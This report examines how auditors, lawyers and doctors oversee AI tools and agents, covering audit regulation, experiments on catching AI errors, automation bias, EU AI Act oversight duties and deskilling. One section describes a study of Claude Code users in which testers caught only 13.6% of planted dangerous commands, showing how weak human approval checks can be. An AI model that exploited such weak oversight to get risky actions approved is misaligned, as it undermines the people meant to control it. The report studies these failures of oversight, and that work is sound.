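An AI procedure that examines every contract misses only 5% when the tool works properly. In one audit out of ten, however, the tool's output is deficient, and the auditors then miss 60%. The audit risk is now:

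0.20 × (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.60) = 2.1%

The AI procedure is much safer, even though its output is deficient in 10% of audits. On these figures, the conventional sample would be the better choice only if the AI's output were deficient in more than about 45% of audits. A rule banning any tool with a noticeable error rate would therefore make some audits worse.

If auditors trust the tool so completely that they miss every misstatement when it fails, the break-even point falls from 45% to about 26%. All these figures are invented for illustration, and a firm would struggle to find the real ones. The FRC leaves the comparison to professional judgement, so the firm that saves money by using a tool also decides whether it is good enough.

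The average also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Auditors who choose samples by hand make mostly unrelated mistakes on different audits, but a shared tool can make the same mistake on every audit. Across 500 audits in which revenue carried this risk, a 2.1% failure rate would mean about ten failures. With a shared tool, there might be very few for several years and then dozens at once, after an update or a new kind of contract. Investors might reasonably prefer a slightly higher average risk to that pattern, but the FRC's test is based only on the expected risk.

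### Which texts are binding

Outside the UK, much of the detail comes from two international boards. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics, and the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing standards. Both depend on national regulators and professional bodies to make their texts binding.

IESBA's *Technology ethics independence considerations* describes the board's approach as revising its code, keeping a permanent expert group and publishing practical guidance. Revisions that took effect in December 2024 require accountants who intend to use a technology's output to decide whether doing so is appropriate for the purpose, and the code has a parallel rule for using an expert's work. Accountants should consider whether the technology has been properly tested for that purpose, and whether they can understand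 and explain it or have access to an expert who can. A firm's certification can show that a tool was properly tested, but someone still has to be able to explain it.

In July 2026, IESBA released a staff paper on characteristics of technology that can create or increase ethical threats: opacity, non-determinism, dependence on data, constant adaptation, autonomy, scalability and speed (IESBA, 2026). Scalability is the danger in the rebate example, where one misunderstanding could affect every audit that uses the tool. The paper emphasises that accountants remain responsible for their judgments however much of the work is automated, and need to develop "appropriate technological literacy". It covers technology in general, but IESBA expects its next technology guidance to be specific to AI.

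The IAASB held eight roundtables in 2025 with more than 240 participants, including auditors, regulators and investors. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) reports that participants saw human oversight as non-negotiable but found it hard to judge whether tools were fit for purpose. In December 2025 the board decided to respond with guidance instead of new rules. *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* sets out four guides on applying the board's quality management standards to AI tools.

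In August 2026, the IAASB also proposed changes to its standards on how auditors respond to risk (ISA 330), what counts as audit evidence (ISA 500) and how auditors analyse trends and relationships in financial data (ISA 520). The revisions would address automated tools and the growing volume of information available to auditors. Unlike the guides, they could eventually create new duties.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Mainly for |
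|---|---|---|
| ISQM (UK) 1 | Binding in the UK | The firm |
| IESBA's code of ethics | Binding where a country or professional body has adopted it | The individual accountant |
| Revisions to ISA 330, 500 and 520 | Proposed | The audit team |
| FRC guidance of March 2026 | Advisory | The firm's central technical teams |
| IESBA staff paper of July 2026 | Advisory | The individual accountant |
| IAASB guides on AI tools | Advisory, with one of four published | The firm and the audit team |

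The published guide covers basic concepts, responsibilities and risk assessment. The IAASB expects to release three more in 2027. The first, due in January or February, covers a firm's work before it deploys a tool. The second, due in April or May, covers using and overseeing a tool during an audit, and the third, due in July or August, covers monitoring tools after deployment. Many auditors will therefore finish their work on companies' 2026 accounts before the guide on overseeing AI appears.

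### The US regulator's position

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates audits of companies listed in the United States, has binding rules on technology but none written specifically for AI. *AI standard setting regulation in audit*, an article by the accountant Svetlana Gadzhieva for California's accountancy society (CalCPA), explains two sets of amendments that apply to audits of calendar year 2026. Under AS 1105, auditors must evaluate whether information they obtain or process with technology is relevant and reliable. Under AS 2301, auditors who use technology to analyse transactions in detail must investigate whether the items it identifies indicate misstatements or weak controls.

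The duty under AS 2301 has the same gap as the FRC's contract example. It covers what auditors must do with the items a tool picks out, but not how to look for items the tool has missed. For the missed items, investors have to rely on the auditor's general duty to gather enough reliable evidence.

The PCAOB has not created a safe harbour, meaning steps that would protect a firm from criticism if it followed them. According to CalCPA, most firms believe existing standards allow them to use AI, but the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this. In *Leading with Clarity*, a November 2025 speech, a PCAOB board member called for guidance on how firms should validate models, document their use and control quality.

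New rules look some way off. In May 2026 the PCAOB's new leaders dropped most of the rule-writing projects they had inherited. Only a project to monitor technology in audits survived from the previous agenda, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). The PCAOB (2026) then asked the public what its priorities for standards and research should be, with comments due by 7 August. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* lists data and technology, including AI, among the potential projects. The consultation drew 33 comments, according to Going Concern's *Firms (and Some Guy Obsessed With China) Have Weighed in*.

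US audits of private companies follow standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, a professional body. CalCPA explains that the institute's documentation rule applies in full to AI. An experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what the AI procedure did, what the team concluded and why, so it is not enough to note that the team used an AI tool.

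### What regulators have found in practice

In 2024, none of the six largest UK firms formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits, according to the FRC's thematic review. The firms did count how many teams used the more popular tools, but mainly to manage software licences. Some said they were developing better monitoring.

This finding weakens the case for tolerating faulty output. A firm needs to know roughly how often an AI procedure and its alternative miss misstatements before it can judge whether the AI procedure lowers audit risk overall. Otherwise, it is relying on the opinion of the people who chose or built the tool.

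Certification of tools was also uneven. All six firms had a certification process, but some had no formal written policy for it, and some had older tools that had never been through it. Only two firms' certification templates explicitly recorded a tool's limitations or restrictions on its use. Other firms said they explained these in training or guidance where relevant. The firms acknowledged that their existing processes might not cover the particular risks of AI, and were planning changes.

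Two years later, firms are using AI for more important work. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that some firms now use generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write audit documentation, and that agents should follow soon. Inspectors increasingly see AI that scores transactions for risk or matches them to evidence, but they saw little generative AI in that year's inspections. The FRC plans to review how the largest firms govern and monitor it. For now, inspections offer almost no evidence on how well auditors supervise agents.

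A CalCPA article reports that US inspectors have criticised audit firms for using AI to find unusual journal entries (the individual bookkeeping records in a company's accounts) without documenting how they had calibrated it, what data it had used or how they had dealt with false alarms. The missing documentation was a deficiency even if the AI's answer was right. The article does not give the number of cases or name the inspection reports. It also mentions a PCAOB board member's warning that inspectors could demand so much documentation that AI becomes harder to defend than manual sampling.

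International evidence is also limited. IFIAR, a forum of national audit regulators, published a report on technology in audits but cautions that it is not a comprehensive assessment of how effective the tools are (IFIAR, 2026).

Ordinary audit inspections show weaknesses in human review. In the UK's 2025–26 inspections, the most significant problem area was impairment, where a company must decide whether its assets have lost value. Inspectors found problems in 49% of the audits where they examined it, most commonly in how auditors had evaluated and challenged the company's key assumptions. The FRC reports that firms attributed their audit shortcomings to overreliance on the previous year's work, too little scepticism and senior reviewers becoming involved too late. Reviewing an agent's work requires much the same scepticism, so staff at firms with these problems may not readily challenge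 a fluent AI summary.

Inspection grades are too crude to measure what a tool contributes. The FRC inspected 116 audits in the year, no more than 20 at any one firm, and only three needed significant improvements. With figures that small, a tool could double the number of serious failures without anyone noticing. Firms would learn more from the trial period before full certification, when teams often run the AI and conventional procedures side by side. They could count the misstatements that each procedure found and the other missed.

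## How reliably professionals catch AI errors

All four professions' rules assume that a competent person who reviews an AI system's work will find its mistakes. Experiments only partly support this. Radiologists who proofread reports for planted errors caught at least 80% of them, while software testers who had to approve an agent's commands caught fewer than 14% of the dangerous ones. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and programming, with much less on lawyers and auditors and almost none on engineers who seal designs.

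### Catch rates, false alarms and rare errors

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of an agent's errors that the reviewer detects. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Judging a reviewer requires both rates, because someone who rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100%.

Suppose an agent decides whether each of 1,000 documents is legally privileged and gets 100 wrong. A lawyer with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% finds 80 of the errors and objects to 45 correct decisions. Nearly two-thirds of the lawyer's objections are justified. Twenty errors remain, a residual error of 2%.

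Now suppose a better agent gets only 10 wrong. At the same rates, the lawyer finds eight of them and raises about 50 false alarms, so only one objection in seven is justified. Many people in that position would object less often and so catch a smaller share of the errors. People also search less thoroughly when they rarely find anything, and so miss more. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and have found it in people looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. A better agent will usually leave fewer errors in total, but its reviewer will probably miss a larger share of them.

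Agreement figures like those from Utah's prescription pilot don't show how reliably doctors catch errors, because a doctor who approved every renewal without reading it would agree with the AI 100% of the time. Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong, so researchers often plant the errors themselves.

### Doctors who received partly wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test of AI training, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the original recommendations, while the other half got a set in which the researchers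 had planted errors in three of the six. The advice was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This gap is an average over all six cases, three of which included wrong advice. If the wrong advice lowered scores only on those three cases, it lowered them by about 28 points.

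The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It also had no untrained group for comparison. The training may have helped somewhat, but it did not make these doctors reliable at catching AI errors.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then let them change their answers after seeing an AI system's answers and citations. The system ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model, and the researchers did not plant its errors. The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the AI was a clear net benefit.

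The important cases for supervision are the 48 in which the physician started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. Physicians who thought none of the citations supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one citation supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so part of the gap may exist because some wrong answers were more plausible than others.

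A source that only appears to support an AI's answer can lead a competent reviewer to abandon a correct answer of their own. This is a problem for anyone who relies on citations as a safeguard, as the FRC does in its example of a tool that summarises board minutes. Citations did help physicians who had started out wrong, who adopted the AI's correct answer 76.9% of the time when a source seemed to support it and 34.0% of the time otherwise.

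Reviewers also reject good work. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compares physicians' reactions to an agentic system and a non-agentic reasoning model. Physicians trusted wrong output at similar rates, 23.9% with the agentic system and 27.4% with the reasoning model. They distrusted correct output 4.6% and 52.9% of the time, respectively, though these rates come from only 5 and 37 cases. A supervisor who reacted as the physicians did to the reasoning model would lose much of the tool's benefit and catch hardly any more errors.

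### Automation bias in reading scans

Automation bias can make a reviewer look less carefully, or see the contrary evidence and give it too little weight. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had worked out the right answer before they dropped it, so they probably gave the contrary evidence too little weight. In radiology, there is good evidence that people also look less carefully.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a 2026 study in the journal *Radiology* that used 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI missed a cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm. When the AI missed the cancer, radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39%, compared with 71% without AI. Eye-tracking showed that radiologists using the AI were less likely to fix their gaze on the cancer and looked at it more briefly (AuntMinnie,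 *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*). An auditor faces a similar risk with a contract that gets a low score, because nothing on the screen flags it for closer review.

In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms for suspicion of cancer with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this experiment the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias.

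The researchers simulated the product, so these figures do not transfer directly to practice. But staff go through much the same sequence when their firm tries a tool on easy work, finds no errors and then extends it to harder work.

Results with an accurate, specialised tool are more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. Pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have made some of the same mistakes unaided. But the AI improved diagnoses far more often than it made them worse. HealthDay's *Generative AI model for draft radiological reporting improves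 documentation efficiency* (2025) reports that, in ordinary hospital practice, radiologists who edited AI-drafted X-ray reports also worked more efficiently while maintaining clinical quality.

People catch errors best when finding them is the whole task, but they still miss some. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues, who planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups in 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and a group of attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. Checking that a cited case exists is probably closer to this task than to reading a mammogram, but judging whether a legal memo has overlooked a contract clause is not.

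### The thinner evidence on lawyers and auditors

Court records show that lawyers often fail to make even the easy checks. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown each year despite sanctions. Some came from people representing themselves. Nobody counts the fabrications that lawyers remove before filing, so the total does not show what share they catch.

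Misdescribed cases are harder to spot. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study of public defenders, one lawyer described asking a commercial legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. Such a tool may report that the courts are split and cite a real case that does not support the answer. The lawyer discovered this by reading the case.

In the best recent experiment on legal work, four University of Minnesota professors gave about 100 law students a series of tasks, ending with a revision of their own memo using AI. The professors did not plant errors. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that weaker memos often improved, while stronger ones sometimes got worse. The students had 20 minutes and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*. Some capable students evidently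 accepted changes they should have refused. However, the participants were not practising lawyers, and the problem concerned an unfamiliar area of property law, where even a good student would struggle to tell an improvement from a mistake.

Experiments on auditors have focused on how willing they are to rely on AI. Gies Business (2026) describes two in which auditors received advice from specialists who had used AI. Auditors who felt their own AI skills were inadequate defensively discounted the advice even when it was good. The researchers tested whether a short self-affirmation exercise would help. Less experienced accountants may also make the opposite error and rely on an AI system even when it reports low confidence, researchers told CFO Dive.

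Holmstrom and Peters have proposed two experiments to test whether automating part of an audit lowers auditors' motivation and therefore the quality of their later judgments (*How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*). A regulator deciding how much review to require would also need to know how many misstatements auditors miss in work that an agent has prepared.

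### Programmers supervising agents

Programmers were the first to use agents at scale, so the best field data come from them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

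Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. Anthropic interprets the higher rate as a move from approving each step to active monitoring. That is plausible, but people interrupt only for problems they notice, and those who have stopped approving each step have more opportunities to interrupt.

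Among agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. California's bar wants oversight to increase with autonomy, but here it decreased as tasks became more complex, partly because approving every step of a long task is impractical. These figures rely on Claude's classifications, and Anthropic could not see any review outside its systems. The gap is less alarming because only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

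Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Still, a plan is easier to judge than a single command, which often means little out of context.

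Anthropic arranged a controlled study with 1,053 paid professional testers to find out whether people were reading the requests. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one request. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Of the testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

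Anthropic released these results while replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to protect. But even if real users did three times as well, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands. A lawyer asked to approve each of the 385 steps in the earlier discovery example would continue far past the point where the testers had almost stopped noticing dangerous commands.

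*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on code written by people. The extra discussion may reflect closer scrutiny, or the code may just have needed more explaining.

### How close the experiments come to professional work

The studies differ a great deal in how often the AI was wrong:

| Study | AI system | How often it was wrong |
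|---|---|---|
| Trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan | ChatGPT-4o, with planted errors | 3 of 6 cases for one group |
| Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram study | Simulated | 12 of the last 40 suggestions |
| 2026 mammogram study | Mammography AI | 28 of 60 cases |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout, with its own errors | About 1 in 8 answers |
| Lung pathology trial | PulmoFoundation, a specialised image model | 2.3% of readings |
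| Anthropic's tester study | Claude Code, with a substituted request | One request per session |

Several of these experiments probably overstate how well professionals catch AI errors, because a reviewer who sees an error in every second case has more reason to be suspicious than one who sees an error once a month. In other respects the experiments may understate it, because a doctor given a written case cannot examine the patient or phone a colleague, and participants do not risk losing their licence if they miss an error.

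The language models tested are also well behind those in use in December 2026. Newer models give wrong advice less often, which improves the reviewer's overall results. The remaining errors are likely to be rarer and less obvious, which should make each one harder to catch. Trials of ChatGPT-4o cannot show the net effect on catch rates.

A larger gap is that most of these experiments test someone reading a single answer. An agent that has worked for several hours leaves a finished product and a long record of decisions, and a reviewer may not see an early mistake in either without knowing where to look. The tester study comes closest to this situation, but it measured whether people noticed one glaring command, not whether they could follow the agent's work.

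### When a reviewer makes the result worse

A reviewer can also lower accuracy by overruling an AI that was right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations, which is a small effect.

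Results varied with whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

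Newer medical trials with language models fit this pattern fairly well. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two trials by Goh and colleagues. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In the other, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

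Whether a professional is a useful reviewer therefore depends on how good they are at the particular task compared with the particular agent, and a licence does not settle that. Even the accountants whom Claude Opus 5 outscored on month-end closing tasks might catch something important if they had information about the client that the agent lacked.

People and AI can also complement each other without one reviewing the other. In a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either people or AI systems alone, because the two made systematically different errors (Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*). This benefit depends on people and AI giving different answers, and a doctor who has already read the AI's diagnosis is less likely to give a different one.

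### What improves detection

Of the factors that may help professionals catch AI errors, expertise in the subject has the most consistent support. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, it more than doubled the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly when the AI's advice was wrong, though the most experienced readers were still wrong more than half the time. In a 2026 study with manipulated AI output, the least experienced radiologists showed automation bias in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*.

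Forming one's own view first probably helps, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians were particularly susceptible to wrong suggestions that appeared early and with little help in interpreting them. However, Everett and colleagues found benefits whether people consulted the AI before or after forming their own view. In Chanda and colleagues' study, all the physicians recorded an answer first, and many still gave up a correct one. Recording an initial view does at least show when the AI changed it, so a firm can check whether those changes were improvements.

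Explaining an AI's output sometimes helps professionals catch its errors. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI were 61.7% accurate, and adding explanations raised this to only 63.9%, which was not statistically significant (AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*). In the 2026 radiology study, heatmaps showing which part of an image had influenced the AI cut automation bias from 41.7% to 20.0% among the least experienced readers. Explanations may work better when readers can compare them directly with the evidence.

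Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people explanations or the AI's stated confidence. Warnings do not seem to be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told the system was unreliable. Adding a second AI does not necessarily solve the problem. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) notes that expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor faults but no more serious ones.

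A lack of feedback may explain some of these disappointing results. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the correct answer after each case. When participants received explanations without this feedback, people working with AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of human or AI alone. When they received both, they did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty interval includes zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

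Professionals seldom get feedback of this kind. An auditor may never learn that a contract was misclassified, and a doctor may not hear what happened to a patient after a renewal. Employers could provide this feedback by planting known errors in routine work and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Planting errors would also make errors more common, which should counter the prevalence effect, and would let the firm measure its reviewers' catch rates. The firm would need a fair number of planted errors to measure these rates precisely. A reviewer who finds 40 of 50 has a measured catch rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%.

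## How supervisors learn the work and keep their skill

A firm can plant errors in the work its reviewers check and measure how many they catch. Professional regulators rarely have such direct evidence. They tend to count hours of training, or to assume that anyone with a licence knows the work well enough to review it. That assumption was reasonable when every senior professional had spent years doing the work, but agents now do many of the tasks those professionals learned from.

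### Hours, examinations, supervised practice and error tests

From 2027, lawyers in New Jersey must spend at least one of the 24 hours of continuing education required every two years on technology. The definition in New Jersey Courts' *Amendments to the Regulations of the Board on Continuing Legal Education* (2026) covers cybersecurity and electronic evidence as well as AI, so a lawyer could comply without learning anything about agents. New Jersey was the fourth state to require training in technology, according to LawNext (2025), but its Supreme Court declined to adopt the duty of technology competence that 40 other states had taken from the ABA's rules.

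A record of training hours shows only that someone attended. In the Pakistani trial, even 20 hours of AI training did not make the doctors reliable at catching the AI's errors. Courts may still treat a course as a remedy. One court ordered a lawyer to pay $4,000 to opposing counsel and attend a class on AI-invented citations, according to Esquire Solutions' *New Jersey High Court Calls for CLE on Artificial Intelligence*.

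Since 2016, instead of completing a fixed quota of training hours, solicitors in England and Wales have had to reflect on what they need to learn and act on it. Their regulator, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), says that some cannot show they do this and that many focus on legal knowledge at the expense of other skills, according to Legal Futures' *SRA unveils plan for beefed-up continuing competence regime*. The SRA (2026) consulted on stricter rules until July 2026. It also wants the power to direct non-solicitors in law firms to take training, which could matter for AI because a paralegal may be running the agent.

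The Solicitors Qualifying Examination does not test whether candidates know that an AI tool may invent a case or expose a client's data, according to Alan Ma of Birmingham City University in New Law Journal's *AI skills gap exposed in solicitor exams*. Ma warns that standards may be uneven if firms are responsible for the training. Adding AI to an entry exam would help, but it would not reach the lawyers who qualified years ago and now supervise most of the work. Passing the exam also would not show that candidates can resist automation bias, since they could define it correctly and still fall for it.

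Supervised practice is closer to the job because a senior colleague sees how the trainee behaves over months of real work. Aspiring solicitors need two years of work experience, but the person who signs it off confirms that the trainee had the opportunity to develop the required skills, not that the trainee has them. None of the professional rules described so far requires a similar period of practice in supervising agents. Even with such a period, the trainee and the senior colleague could both miss an error and think the review went well.

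A test with planted errors avoids that problem and, if it includes enough sound work, measures false alarms as well as the catch rate. None of the four professions' rules described so far requires one for AI. A practical difficulty is that a short test can misjudge candidates. Suppose a regulator wants reviewers to catch at least 80% of errors and gives each candidate 20 to find. With a pass mark of 16, someone whose true catch rate is 60% would pass only about 5% of the time, but someone who exactly meets the 80% standard would fail 37% of the time. Lowering the pass mark to 14 would cut that failure rate to about 9%, but the weaker reviewer would then pass about 25% of the time.

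A longer test would separate the two better, and so would errors that a firm plants in routine work over a year. Planted errors would also show how reviewers perform when they do not know they are being tested. A regulator could inspect those results instead of running its own examination, but it would have to check that the firm had not planted only easy errors.

### The EU's general rules on overseers

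The European Union's AI Act applies across professions. It separates providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, from deployers, who use them in their work. A hospital or law firm that buys an agent is normally a deployer. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 softened one of the Act's rules on competence and delayed the other two:

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
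| 4 | Providers and deployers support the AI literacy of their staff | 2 February 2025, with new wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems assign suitable people to oversee them | The same dates as Article 14 |

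Article 4 originally required organisations to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. An online guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, describes this as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That exaggerates the change, because the original required a sufficient level only to the organisation's "best extent". But an employer can now comply more easily while some of its staff learn very little. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

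The wording of the European Commission's *Article 14* is more demanding. A high-risk system must enable its overseers to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and examines how hard the awareness rule would be to enforce. The experiment in which a warning failed to stop clinicians following wrong advice supports this criticism. Even with a well-designed system, oversight can fail if the deployer gives an overseer 200 cases an hour.

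The European Commission's *Article 26* puts part of the duty on the deployer, which must assign supervisors who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The amendments did not change this sentence, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. "Authority" and "support" are useful additions to the usual professional standard, because a junior doctor who spots an error may lack the standing to stop the system or the time to investigate it.

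The Act does not define the necessary competence. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that some organisations cite an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. A chart may show who has authority, but not whether that person can recognise a wrong answer. The Commission may eventually clarify what competence is needed, because the 2026 amendments require its guidelines to cover Article 26.

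Few agents used by lawyers or auditors are likely to fall under Articles 14 and 26. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not AI that helps lawyers advise clients, and it does not mention auditing. The articles are likely to cover more of the agents used in medicine, because many AI medical devices count as high-risk. For these devices, the Commission may limit Article 14 where product law already gives equal protection, but it cannot limit Article 26 in this way. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

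### Whether routine use of AI erodes skill

Expertise in the work itself is the factor most consistently linked to catching AI errors, and training in AI cannot replace it. Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths called polyps. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps in late 2021. From then on, the tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from roughly three months before the tool arrived and three months after.

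Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and suspected overreliance on AI.

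Heavier workload is a serious rival explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may search less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The largest falls came at the two centres with the highest initial detection rates, possibly in part because those rates had been high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall.

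Three months also seems too short for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to forget what a polyp looks like. If AI caused the decline, it more likely did so by changing how they paid attention. A separate experiment found that doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when they used such a tool, and this habit may have carried over to days without it.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using an AI tool. Six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

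The two results may be compatible. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the tool. Their trial also does not rule out a real loss, because its margin of error includes a fall among experienced doctors from 28% to about 23%. The trial counted only larger polyps, so it could have missed a decline in finding small ones.

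Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection rates without AI did not fall after the tool was introduced. Doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some deskilling. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence inconsistent, and the search reported in *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in medicine only in the Polish study. So routine use of AI might weaken unaided performance, but nobody has shown that the effect is permanent. All of this evidence concerns spotting things on a screen. An auditor's scepticism or a lawyer's sense of what a contract is missing may fade faster, more slowly or not at all.

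### Juniors who never learn the work

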